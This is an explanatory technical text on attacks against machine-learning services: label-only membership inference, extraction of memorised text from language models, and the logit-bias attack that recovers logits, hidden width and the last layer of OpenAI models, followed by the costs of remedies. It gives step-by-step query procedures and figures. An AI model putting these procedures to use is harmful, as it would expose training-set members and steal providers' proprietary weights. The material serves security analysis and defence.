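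### Distance in place of a score

A defence that preserves every label cannot stop an attack that uses only labels. The simplest such attack calls a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. On an equal mix of members and non-members, its accuracy is

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack. The networks in Shokri and colleagues' table had test accuracies of 66 and 55 per cent. If they classified nearly all their training records correctly, the gap attack would reach about 67 and 73 per cent. The label-only attack achieved almost exactly the same accuracies, so it may have relied on little more than whether the label was right.

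It also queried the target only once per record. Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that a caller who can send altered versions of the record learns much more. The idea is easiest to see in logistic regression, where the label changes on the line w·x + b = 0. An input's distance from that line is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The two-feature model used earlier has weights 1.5 and −0.8 and intercept 0.4, so ‖w‖ is 1.7. The input (0, 0) has a score of 0.599 and lies 0.4 / 1.7 = 0.24 from the line. The input (1, 0) has a score of 0.870 and lies 1.9 / 1.7 = 1.12 from it. The more confident the model, the farther the input is from the boundary, so a caller who measures distances can rank records by confidence without seeing a score.

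No such exact formula holds for a deep network, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected the relationship to survive approximately. Their main attack has four steps:

1. Send the record. If the label is wrong, set the distance to zero.
2. Otherwise, find any input that gets a different label, and move from it towards the record until the label is about to change.
3. Move along the boundary, using the labels of nearby inputs as a guide, to find the boundary point closest to the record.
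4. Call the record a member if the distance exceeds a threshold chosen on a shadow model.

A simpler version adds random noise to many copies of the record and counts how often the label stays the same. If the record is an image, the caller can also shift or rotate it slightly.

The next table compares the accuracy, in percent, of these attacks with that of an attack on full scores. The label-only figures come from the noise version with 10,000 queries per record, except for MNIST, where they come from the boundary search. The location records show which places people in Bangkok visited.

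| Dataset | Gap attack | Scores | Scores with MemGuard | Labels only, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 73.9 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| Shopping | 67.1 | 86.1 | 50.0 | 87.4 |
| Locations | 72.1 | 92.6 | 50.0 | 89.2 |
| Census income | 58.7 | 59.9 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
| MNIST digits | 53.2 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 57.8 |

On CIFAR-100 without MemGuard, the boundary search reached 88.0 per cent, compared with 88.1 per cent for the attack that used scores. Combining the boundary search with shifted images raised its result to 89.2 per cent.

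MemGuard reduced the score-based attack to guessing but had no effect on the label-only attacks. Choquette-Choo and colleagues blame its designers' tests, in which the attackers had tuned their classifiers on undefended models and still trusted the distorted scores. The 50.0 per cent figures should have raised doubts because they are lower than the gap attack's. Those attackers would have done better to ignore the scores and check whether the label was right.

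Hiding or distorting the scores doesn't change the model. It still fits its training records more closely than other records, and a caller can detect this by measuring how much a record must change before its label changes. The restriction does make the attack more expensive. On CIFAR-10, a label-only attack needed about 2,500 queries per record to match the score-based attack, which needed one. That came to $0.25 per record at the prices Choquette-Choo and colleagues used. Even with fewer than 100 queries, their attacks beat the gap attack by 4 percentage points. They doubted that a cap on queries would help, since a caller can open several accounts.

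These accuracy figures overstate the practical danger in many settings, because the models were small and heavily overfitted and half the candidates were members. *OSLO* (2024), a later label-only attack, criticises earlier ones for needing many queries and for finding few members when false alarms must be rare. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that their attacks found nearly all members, so the 80.3 per cent accuracy on the hospital data implies that they also flagged about 39 per cent of non-members. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates were members, the attack would flag about 4,000 people, of whom 97 or 98 per cent would not be members.

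### Defences applied during training

A provider can instead reduce the difference between members and non-members when it trains the model. One way is L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so discourages a close fit to individual records. In Shokri and colleagues' shopping experiment, a moderate penalty cut the score-based attack's accuracy from 92 to 77 per cent and raised the model's accuracy from 66 to 72 per cent. A penalty ten times as strong cut the attack's accuracy to 53 per cent but lowered the model's to 63. The hospital model's accuracy fell further, from 55 to 35 per cent, at the setting that reduced the attack to near chance.

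Differential privacy formally guarantees that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. Training usually achieves this by adding random noise to each parameter update. Because every answer comes from the same trained parameters, repeated queries cannot average this noise away, as they could if fresh noise were added to each answer. The guarantee therefore holds whatever queries a caller sends, and however many.

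Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested both defences, along with several others, against their label-only attacks. Only differentially private training and strong L2 regularisation consistently reduced the leak, including for unusual records, which are the easiest to identify, but both made the models considerably less accurate. To match an undefended model's accuracy, differentially private training needed an ε above 100. At that level, a single record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than 10^43, so the privacy guarantee is practically meaningless. The best compromise was to start from a model trained on other, non-private data and use differential privacy for the remaining training.

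Some training methods also fail to stop label-only attacks. Adversarial regularisation trains the model against a membership classifier that uses its scores. This held a score-based attack to within 3 percentage points of chance, but label-only attacks did much better. Training on shifted copies of each image raised a CIFAR-10 model's test accuracy from 49.7 to 58.7 per cent, but made the model easier to attack with shifted images because it had also learned to recognise those copies.

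### Extracting text from language models

A language model can leak a training record more directly, by writing it out. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) shows that differential privacy reduces this risk without ruling it out, because it limits only how much training on a text raises the chance of reproducing it above what someone could achieve without the model. For a secret with a one-in-a-million chance of being guessed, ε = 1 allows at most about 2.7 in a million, but for a passage with a prior chance of 50 per cent, such as a standard legal notice, the limit is 73 per cent. When Liu, Evans and Xiong fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on company emails with differential privacy, fewer passages could be extracted, but lowering ε further brought only limited gains.

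They therefore propose measuring extraction by the number of queries it takes. A service is (l, b)-inextractable if a caller needs at least 2^b queries, on average, to make it produce any protected sequence of l tokens. If the caller's best chance in one attempt is 1 in 1,024, b is 10.

That chance depends on the settings the interface permits. In the four-token example from the first section, B has a probability of 0.251. Some services offer top-k sampling, which discards all but the k most probable tokens. If the protected text continues with B, a caller can set k = 2 and a very high temperature, which makes A and B almost equally likely and raises B's chance to nearly 0.5. With k = 3, the same method raises C from 0.056 to nearly 0.333. A token ranked r-th can reach a probability of at most 1/r. A 50-token passage in which 47 tokens rank first and the others rank second, third and fourth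 could therefore come out once in 24 attempts, so b would be about 4.6. A cap on temperature makes this harder. At T = 2, the same values of k raise B to only 0.378 and C to only 0.151.

The caller needs to know the token's rank to choose k well, so the measure also includes m, the number of top probabilities the service reveals. It assigns 1/r to a token of rank r within the top m, and the model's ordinary probability to any other token. A token ranked 25th with a probability of 0.001 counts as 0.04 if the service reveals 25 values, but as 0.001 if it reveals 20. The measure is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the caller already knows the text and can choose new settings for every token.

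Liu and colleagues tested defences on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, using passages from books as the protected text. At the threshold b = 32, or about 4.3 billion queries, 20 per cent of passages counted as extractable. Two further rounds of training, one to follow instructions and one to discourage verbatim copying, cut that share to 0.4 per cent. Adding limits on API access reduced it to 0.03 per cent.

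They regard a lower m as a useful defence by itself, and their results show that a fixed k also limits extraction. In a separate test on web text with k fixed at 40, no more than about 1.5 per cent of 50-token sequences could be extracted, even with 100,000 attempts at each. A sequence with even one token ranked below 40th could never appear. Hiding probabilities gives less protection if callers can still change k and temperature, because they can try different values without seeing the ranks. Liu and colleagues suggest restricting those settings as well.

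Neither limit protects a passage in which every token ranks first, because greedy decoding reproduces the whole passage in a single query, with b equal to 0, even if the service returns no probabilities.

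## Logit bias combined with log probabilities at OpenAI and Google

Logit bias changes the logits of only the tokens a caller names, whereas temperature and top-k sampling act on the whole vocabulary. Until March 2024, OpenAI's API let callers set a logit bias and read log probabilities in the same request. A caller could add a bias between −100 and 100 to as many as 300 tokens, and the API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, calculated after the bias. Google also offered both features, and added support for them to its Python library in a single release on 11 December 2023 (Google, 2023).

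Neither feature looks dangerous by itself. An OpenAI help page illustrates logit bias with the example of a website for microwave recipes. A bias of 5 on the token for "microwave" made the word more likely to appear, while a bias of 1 often had no effect and a bias of 10 made it appear too often. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* recommends log probabilities for checking whether a retrieved text contains the answer to a question, and for deciding when to suggest a word to someone typing. Five log probabilities per position seem to reveal little about the other 100,000 or so tokens.

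Carlini and colleagues had the idea for their attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the interfaces companies were selling. They had a working version in November and told the affected companies in December. Before the paper came out, Google restricted the combined use of logit bias and log probabilities, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024.

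### Bringing a withheld token into view

In the four-token example, A, B, C and D have logits 3.0, 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. A service that returns only the top two log probabilities gives −0.384 for A and −1.384 for B.

The caller now sends the same text with a bias of 10 on C. This raises C's logit to 10.5 and its probability to nearly 1, so the service returns −0.001 for C and −7.501 for A. Both numbers depend on the new sum of exponentials, S′, which the caller does not know:

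y_A = z_A − ln S′

y_C = z_C + b − ln S′

Subtracting the second line from the first removes S′:

z_A − z_C = y_A − y_C + b = −7.501 + 0.001 + 10 = 2.5

This is the true gap, 3.0 − 0.5. The same request with the bias on D gives 4.0. The caller then has every logit relative to A, and applying the softmax to these gives all four log probabilities. (Carlini and colleagues' paper prints the formula with a minus sign before the bias. That must be a slip, since it would give −17.5 here. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, who found the leak independently, have the sign right.)

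When the API returns five log probabilities per answer, the caller can bias four tokens at a time and use the fifth place for the most likely unbiased token, which serves as the reference. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then takes 25,000 queries for each prompt. OpenAI's limit of 300 biased tokens doesn't affect this attack, because only five log probabilities come back. The bias has to exceed the gap between the reference and the tokens being tested, and the maximum bias of 100 was enough.

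Sending 25,000 separate queries wastes tokens. The caller pays for at least one token sent and one received per query, and gpt-3.5-turbo added about seven tokens of overhead, so getting four logits took nine tokens. Carlini and colleagues reduced this by making the model write a single token, x, repeatedly. They gave x a large bias and four other tokens a smaller one, which put those four in the top five but below x. Each x lengthens the text by one token, so the model calculates a new vector and the service returns four logits for what is in effect a new prompt. Ten repetitions use 18 tokens and yield 40 logits, or 0.45 tokens per logit instead of 2.25.

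The caller could once have done this more directly, because OpenAI used to return log probabilities for the tokens of the prompt as well as the answer. One request would have covered many prompts. OpenAI withdrew that combination in 2023, but callers could still choose what the model wrote.

### How the permitted bias changes the effect of rounding

Carlini and colleagues also considered a much stricter interface that returns only the top token's log probability and allows a bias of either 0 or −1 on each token. A caller can't use a negative bias on D to make the API return D's log probability. But D's logit contributes to S, the sum that determines every probability, so lowering that logit makes A slightly more likely.

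Write p_t for the probability of the token t that the caller wants to measure. It contributes p_t S to the sum, and a bias of −1 divides that contribution by e. The new sum is

S′ = S − p_t S + p_t S / e = S [1 + (1/e − 1) p_t]

The top token's own logit has not changed. Its log probability is y_top without the bias and y′_top with it, and the difference is

y_top − y′_top = ln S′ − ln S = ln [1 + (1/e − 1) p_t]

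Solving for the probability gives

p_t = [exp(y_top − y′_top) − 1] / (1/e − 1)

With a bias of −1 on D, A's log probability moves from −0.3841 to −0.3762. The old value minus the new one is −0.0079, and the formula gives p_D = 0.012, the correct value. One query per token, plus one without any bias, is enough.

Rounding to two decimals defeats this calculation but not the earlier one, as the table shows.

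| Bias on D | A's log probability | Rounded | D's log probability | Rounded | What the caller works out from the rounded values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.384 | −0.38 | not returned | | |
| −1 | −0.376 | −0.38 | not returned | | D has probability 0 (true value 0.012) |
| +10 | −6.004 | −6.00 | −0.004 | 0.00 | A's logit exceeds D's by 4.0 (true value 4.0) |

Applying a bias of −1 to a token changes the top log probability by about 0.63 p_t, where p_t is the token's original probability. A change of 0.01, one rounding step, requires a p_t of about 1.6 per cent, but the average in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is 0.001 per cent. Measuring the effect of biasing an average token takes about six decimal places. With a large positive bias, the reported log probabilities instead reflect the whole gap between two logits, and rounding both values changes that gap by at most 0.01.

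The caller can remove even that error by adjusting the bias. With a bias near 20, D's probability is so close to 1 that A's log probability is almost exactly 4 − b. The rounded value changes from −16.00 to −16.01 as b passes 20.005. The unrounded value at that point is −16.005, so the gap must be 20.005 − 16.005 = 4.000. The same search for a rounding edge recovered the weights of a logistic regression, except that the caller adjusted a feature instead of the bias.

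A reference token is useful but not essential. Suppose the service returns only the top value, rounded to two decimals, but accepts a bias of any size. If D wins with probability P after a bias of b, its original probability is

p_D = 1 / [1 + exp(b) (1/P − 1)]

At b = 10 the rounded log probability is 0.00, so P appears to be exactly 1 and the formula wrongly gives p_D = 1. At b = 5 the rounded value is −0.43, which gives p_D = 0.0124, within 1 per cent of the truth. The service rounds both values in the same way, but the second gives a good estimate because the smaller bias makes D the most likely token without pushing its probability close to 1.

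A cap on the bias therefore makes rounding much more effective than it is against a caller who can use the full range. With a large vocabulary, the caller could in principle still get around the rounding by also putting a bias of −1 on other tokens, chosen so that the top value lies just short of a rounding edge, and then checking whether adding D moves it past that edge. The number of queries needed would depend on how steady the service's numbers are between requests.

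### Recovery from the chosen token alone

A provider could stop returning log probabilities altogether. At temperature 0, the service then returns only the token with the highest logit after the bias is applied. Without a bias, that token is A. The caller can still measure the gap between the logits of A and D by finding the smallest bias on D that makes the service return D instead.

The model answers D with a bias of 50, 25, 12.5 or 6.25, but answers A again at 3.125. Each of the next five trials uses the midpoint between the largest bias that failed and the smallest that worked, and together they show that the gap is between 3.906 and 4.004. Ten queries have narrowed a range of 100 to less than 0.1, and each further query halves it. Morris and colleagues described the same method in 2023, in a study of hidden prompts. The method cannot measure a token whose logit is more than 100 below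 the top one, though a caller can extend the range somewhat by also lowering the leading tokens. For most models and prompts that Carlini and colleagues used, every token was within 100 of the top one.

Testing one token at a time reveals little per query, because the answer is always A or D when it could be any of 100,000 tokens. OpenAI allows biases on up to 300 tokens at once, so the caller can give each a different bias and see which one the service returns. Suppose the biases are 0 for A, 1.5 for B, 2 for C and 5 for D. Adding them to the logits gives 3.0, 3.5, 2.5 and 4.0, so the service returns D. The caller learns that D's logit is at most 5 below A's, at most 3.5 below B's and at most 3 below C's. With 300 tokens, each answer gives hundreds of such inequalities, which a program uses to narrow the range of possible values for every logit as more answers arrive.

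How well this works depends on the choice of biases. Carlini and colleagues first set each token's bias to cancel the midpoint of its current range, which made the tokens' estimated logits equal. Tokens with wide ranges then ranked first too often, and the caller learned little about the others. Their best method chooses biases that give the tokens more equal chances of ranking first, which makes the answer harder to predict and so more informative.

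The table compares all these attacks. A logit recovered to one more bit of precision has half the error.

| What the service returns | Attack | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log probabilities | Four tokens against a reference | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top five log probabilities | Five tokens, no reference | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top log probability | Bias of −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
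| Token only | Binary search on one token | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Token only | Many tokens, biases from midpoints | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Token only | Many tokens, chances of winning evened out | 18.0 | 3.7 |

In theory, the five-token attack needs only 0.2 queries per logit. It extends the formula for p_D above to five tokens and, like that formula, loses precision when the bias is large because it subtracts nearly equal numbers. In practice, the caller has to repeat queries with different biases and still gets a less precise result than with a reference token.

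The best attack without log probabilities needed about 15 times as many queries as the best attack with them, and its result was still precise to 18 bits. Carlini and colleagues also calculated the minimum number of queries such an attack would need. An answer that names one of 300 tokens carries at most 8.2 bits. Specifying a logit anywhere in a range of 100 units to 18 binary places takes 24.6 bits, so each logit needs at least 3.0 queries, compared with the 3.7 they achieved. The calculation assumes that logits are spread evenly over the range, but most real logits lie close together, and a caller who exploited that might need fewer queries.

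### From logits to the hidden width

The logits recovered for one prompt apply only to that prompt. But logits recovered from enough prompts show a pattern that comes from the model's last layer.

This layer is the matrix W that turns the hidden vector into logits. The table shows a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of 2. The first prompt gives the logits used so far.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, vector (1, 1) | Prompt 2, vector (2, −1) | Prompt 3, vector (3, 0) |
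|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| C | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| D | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

The third column of logits is the sum of the first two because the third vector is the sum of the first two and W is linear. Any other prompt would also give a combination of those two columns. Lists of four logits can in general span four independent directions, but this model's lists span only two. The number of independent directions among a matrix's columns is its rank, which here equals the hidden width.

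The same relationship holds for logits that a caller recovers relative to A. The gaps for B, C and D are −1, −2.5 and −4 for the first prompt, −2, −3.5 and −5 for the second, and −3, −6 and −9 for the third. The third set is again the sum of the other two. A caller who had measured only the −3 and −6 for the third prompt could have calculated the −9 without another query.

To find a model's hidden width h, the caller collects logits for more than h prompts and calculates the rank of the matrix they form. The logits contain small errors, so no column is exactly a combination of the others. The caller therefore uses singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the columns vary and gives each a size, called a singular value. Only h singular values would be nonzero in exact arithmetic, but the errors make the rest tiny instead of zero, so the caller finds h by counting the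 values before the sudden drop.

Carlini and colleagues first tried this on open models, whose widths anyone can check. Pythia-1.4B has a width of 2,048. With fewer prompts than that, the singular values showed no drop, because every new prompt still added a direction. Beyond 2,048 prompts, the number of large singular values stopped growing. On five of six open models, including LLaMA 65B (width 8,192), the estimated width was exact or one too low. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because the model used only 757 directions at its normal numerical precision. The other 11 became visible only when the researchers ran it at a higher precision. Storing the weights of LLaMA 7B in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 made no meaningful difference to the attack.

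The caller needs logits for only slightly more than h tokens to find the width h. For a width of 4,096, this takes about 17 million logits, or roughly 4 million queries at four logits each. Recovering the whole last layer with a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 410 million logits, or about 100 million queries.

### Recovering the last layer

In the toy model, the caller already has something very close to W. The first two columns of logits form a matrix with rows (3, 3), (2, 1), (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, −2). This is W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden vectors. With measurement errors, singular value decomposition does the same job better, because it combines many more prompts than the minimum. Writing the logits as a matrix Q, with one column per prompt, it produces

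Q = U Σ Vᵀ

where Σ contains the singular values. Keeping only the h large ones, the product U Σ equals W G, where G is an h × h matrix that the caller does not know.

More queries cannot remove G entirely, because different models can produce identical outputs. Doubling the first column of W and halving the first entry of every hidden vector leaves all the logits unchanged. Token A's row becomes (4, 1), the first vector becomes (0.5, 1), and the logit is still 3.0. Carlini and colleagues proved that this obstacle remains in transformers, the type of network used in nearly all large language models.

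They found a way to narrow the possibilities for G. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length before the last layer, so all the vectors lie on a sphere and G can only be a rotation or reflection. But the calculation has about h²/2 unknowns, and its running time can grow with the sixth power of h, so doubling h multiplies the time by up to 64. They demonstrated it on Pythia-14M, a very small model. Production models often store weights as 4-bit or 8-bit integers, which would in theory rule out nearly every other G, but finding the right one is a hard problem in general.

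A caller who knows only the gaps between logits also lacks one component of W. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all the logits for a prompt by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that floating-point rounding can expose this amount to a caller who sees only tokens.

Their attack relies on the way computers store numbers. In the common 32-bit format, the spacing between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. It is about 0.0000019 just below 32 and 0.0000038 just above. For example, two tokens might have logits of 30 and 28 after one prompt, and 29.875 and 27.875 after another, a gap of 2 in both cases. The caller adds 2 to the first token's logit and 4.0000014 to the second's.

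In the first case, the exact totals are 32 and 32.0000014. The second rounds down to 32, and the service returns the first token if its tie rule favours that token. In the other case, the exact totals are 31.875 and 31.8750014. Representable numbers are closer together here, so the second total rounds up to 31.8750019 and the service returns the second token. With that tie rule, the same biased query returns different tokens in the two cases, even though their probabilities are the same.

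A caller who chooses such biases in sequence can recover two logits exactly in at most 52 queries, if the caller knows the logits' approximate range and the service performs the addition as assumed. Chen and Gong tested a more general version of this method on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, running on three widely used serving programs. On each program, it recovered the logits for all 128 prompts, with an average of about 119 calls per prompt. They then used token choices alone to extract the complete last layer of a tiny story-writing model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a width of 64. The result still contained the unknown G, but it included the missing component, and the relative error was below 0.000004. This took about 14,300 token choices per prompt, fewer than 300 of which were used to find the missing amount.

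Chen and Gong ran all these services themselves and kept the conditions fixed. When they changed the number of requests processed together, the last digits of some logits changed. A commercial service handles a varying mix of customers, so its logits would be less stable.

An interface could also list the tokens in order of probability without giving the probabilities. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found that rankings alone were enough to recover the last layer approximately, but that returning only a short enough part of the ranking prevented this.

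### Results on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission, using the reference-token method because it was the cheapest and most precise. The last column gives the typical error in each recovered weight after the researchers used the true weights to find G.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer | Error in the last layer |
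|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not reported |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not reported |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not reported |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. At its request, the researchers withheld the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. They published the widths of the three older models, which OpenAI had retired by then, and deleted the data they had collected. In their tests on open models, random starting weights differed from the true ones by about 0.02, which can be compared with the values in the last column.

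The paper is inconsistent about how many final layers the researchers extracted. The text says that the attack worked on all five models, but the notes to the results say that the researchers did not carry it out on the last three, to keep the weights secure. The cautious reading is that they extracted only the final layers of ada and babbage. The often quoted cost of under $2,000 for extracting gpt-3.5-turbo's final layer is an estimate for the instruct version, and the estimate for the chat version is four times as high. Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable to the same attack, but the published measurements cover only OpenAI's models.

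In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, who had no such agreement with OpenAI, published an estimate of one of the two withheld widths, about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

Carlini and colleagues also used the logits to learn how a model standardises the hidden vector before the last layer. The two common methods are LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the vector's entries and so removes a direction, and RMSNorm, which skips that subtraction. If the caller subtracts the average logit vector from each logit vector, the rank therefore falls by one for a model with LayerNorm and stays the same for one with RMSNorm. The researchers saw the rank fall in the data from ada and babbage.

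### The limit to one layer

The last layer holds a small share of a large model's parameters. In LLaMA 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, which is 2 per cent of the total. The layer alone is not enough to run the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it, though the width is a clue to the model's total size and the layer might help with other attacks.

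They also saw no obvious way to reach the next layer down. The attack works because sums of hidden vectors produce sums of logits, but earlier parts of the network contain steps that don't preserve sums. One common step replaces negative numbers with zero. In the toy model, it turns (2, −1) into (2, 0) and leaves (1, 1) and (3, 0) unchanged. Adding (1, 1) and (2, 0) now gives (3, 1) instead of (3, 0), so the pattern that revealed the width is lost.

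Later research studied the rest of the model without trying to recover its layers. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) examined logits for whole sequences of tokens, not just the next one, and found that they too have approximately low rank, which the last layer alone does not explain. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proved that a caller with access to full logits can learn to imitate any model with this property. The imitation produces text with nearly the same probabilities as the original, and the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. That can still be far too many queries to pay for, and the proof assumes an interface that returns logits directly. A caller who had to recover each logit through biased queries would need many more.

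## The remedies for the logit-bias leak and their costs

The attack on OpenAI's models required a caller who could raise any token's logit, reported scores that changed as a result, and a last layer narrower than the vocabulary. A provider can remove any of these conditions. Carlini and colleagues, who published the attack, listed eight possible remedies and warned that these would sacrifice some functionality.

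### Limits on the bias

The simplest remedy is to remove logit bias. Callers can then see the scores of the most likely tokens but cannot reveal the scores of others. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so Carlini and colleagues could not use the attack on its models. Finlayson and colleagues thought removal would work because they knew of no way to recover all the logits without a bias.

Carlini and colleagues were less sure, since unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might also leak logits. In the four-token example, A's logit is 4.0 above D's, so at temperature T, D appears exp(−4/T) times as often as A in random draws. That is about 2 Ds for every 100 As at T = 1, but about 37 at T = 4. A caller can work out the logit gap by counting the draws. Capping the temperature makes this method slow for rare tokens.

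Removing the logit-bias setting would affect many honest callers. OpenAI's help page shows how to ban the word "time" so that the model continues "Once upon a" with "midnight dreary". The caller has to ban two tokens, because "time" with a space in front is a separate token. A company moving its products from OpenAI to Gemini asks for the setting in *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a post on Google's developer forum. Many of its products used logit bias to ban words or to make the model choose from a short list of labels.

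Researchers also use logit bias to imitate fine-tuning on a large model they cannot train. They run two small models of their own, one fine-tuned for the task and one not, subtract the second model's logits from the first's, and add the difference to the large model's logits. If fine-tuning raised the small model's logit for B by 1.5, a bias of 1.5 raises the large model's logit for B from 2.0 to 3.5, which is higher than its logit for A.

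Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens. This would still let a caller ban "time", but not make "microwave" more likely in a recipe or imitate fine-tuning. They wrote that such a list would still prevent the attack. That is too optimistic if the service calculates its scores after applying the ban. Banning D removes its share of the sum of exponentials, so A's log probability rises from −0.3841 to −0.3715. The caller can then calculate

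p_D = 1 − exp(y_A − y′_A) = 1 − exp(−0.0126) = 0.0125

which is D's true probability. This is their own attack with a bias of −1, except that a ban changes the score more. The service would have to report scores from before the ban or round them coarsely.

Even without scores, a caller at temperature 0 could learn the order of the top tokens by banning each one as the model returns it, up to the length of the ban list. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues showed that a caller can approximate the last layer from a long enough ranking, so the provider would need to keep the list short.

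A provider can also keep logit bias but limit how often a caller can use it on the same prompt. To find the hidden width h, a caller needs more than h logits for each prompt. In the toy model with a width of 2, two logits reveal nothing about the width, because any pair of values could come from some hidden vector, so the caller needs a third logit to test the pattern.

Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed allowing at most h̃/5 biased queries per prompt, where h̃ is the largest width the provider wants to conceal and 5 is the number of logits one answer can yield. Concealing widths up to 8,192 would mean a limit of 1,638. The provider can't base the limit on the model's real width, because the limit would then reveal that width.

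Few honest callers would send one prompt 1,638 times with different biases. But to limit such queries, the service would have to record all prompts and count them across all customers, since an attacker can open several accounts. Carlini and colleagues warn that this shared count creates serious privacy risks. For example, a caller whose queries were refused early would learn that somebody else had sent the same prompt.

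A provider could also look for suspicious queries and block the accounts that send them. Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers have often evaded such detectors, so this remedy would need better detectors than researchers have built so far.

### Fewer scores, or noisier ones

If the service stops returning log probabilities, the caller can still search for the bias at which one token overtakes another, but this takes many more queries.

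Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of collecting enough logits to determine the last layer of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, up to the usual unknown matrix. Assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, they put it at $512 with log probabilities and $16,384 without. The second figure looks too low. It is based on eight queries per token to locate a logit to within a millionth in a range of 100, but repeatedly halving the range to reach that precision takes 27. At the same price per query, the cost would be about $55,000. Carlini and colleagues' method of biasing many tokens at once needs only 3.7 queries per logit, which would reduce the cost to about $7,600, though with less precise results.

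A caller has to extract the last layer only once. After that, 4,096 logits are enough to calculate the other 96,000 or so for any new prompt, and Finlayson and colleagues note that the caller could publish the layer for others to use. The copy remains valid until the provider retrains that layer, so someone who made it while log probabilities were available could still use it after the provider withdrew them.

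Honest callers would no longer be able to do anything that depends on a score. For example, Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide for developers, suggests accepting a classification only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold such as 90 per cent, and flagging it as ambiguous when the top two labels have similar scores.

Adding noise to the logits would keep these uses but make them less reliable. In the four-token example, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each logit would typically change A's probability of 0.681 by about 0.03.

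In a preliminary test of this defence, Carlini and colleagues added random noise to logits they had already recovered from GPT-2, ada and babbage, then extracted the last layer again. The same prompt always got the same noise, as in Denning's random-sample queries, so a caller couldn't average it away by repeating the prompt. They compared the result with the true layer for GPT-2, and with the layer they had extracted without noise for ada and babbage.

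The test measured how noise affected the extraction error, but not how it affected the model's text or the usefulness of its scores. It therefore doesn't show whether a service could add enough noise to stop the attack and still satisfy its customers. A caller could also use more prompts, since noise that differs from prompt to prompt partly averages out when the caller looks for the pattern the outputs share.

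Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's service already had some accidental noise. The same query could return slightly different numbers, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They worked around this by biasing three tokens at a time instead of four, which left the two most likely tokens visible and unbiased. The gap between those two differed slightly for each copy, so the caller could use it to sort the answers by copy. They estimated that with four copies, this would raise the price from $512 to $2,724.

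### Changes to the last layer

A provider could also leave the interface as it is and change the model, so that its logits no longer reveal the width.

Carlini and colleagues suggested splitting the last layer in two, with a nonlinear step in between. The intermediate vector would have to be longer than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second matrix would have more than 10 billion entries, which exceeds the total number of parameters in LLaMA 7B. An ordinary last layer of width 4,096 would have 410 million.

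Finlayson and colleagues discussed models that read and write single bytes instead of tokens. A byte has only 256 values, fewer than the width of any large model, so the logits vary in every possible direction and their rank does not reveal the width. Such models also avoid some problems caused by cutting text into tokens. But the provider would have to train a new model, which made this the most expensive remedy they considered.

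An easier option is to disguise the width of an existing model. The provider adds extra columns to the last layer, at right angles to the real ones, and appends a random number to the hidden vector for each extra column. In the toy model, the real columns are (2, 1, 0, −1) and (1, 1, 0.5, 0), and the provider could add (0.01, −0.01, 0, 0.01). If the random number for the first prompt is 1.5, the logits change from 3.0, 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 to 3.015, 1.985, 0.5 and −0.985. The text hardly changes, but a caller who collects logits for several prompts finds three independent directions and concludes that the width is 3.

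Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. The method barely affects honest callers, but it protects only the width. A caller can still extract the real columns, mixed with the false ones, up to a larger unknown matrix. The random numbers must also stay the same each time a prompt is repeated.

### Separating the two features

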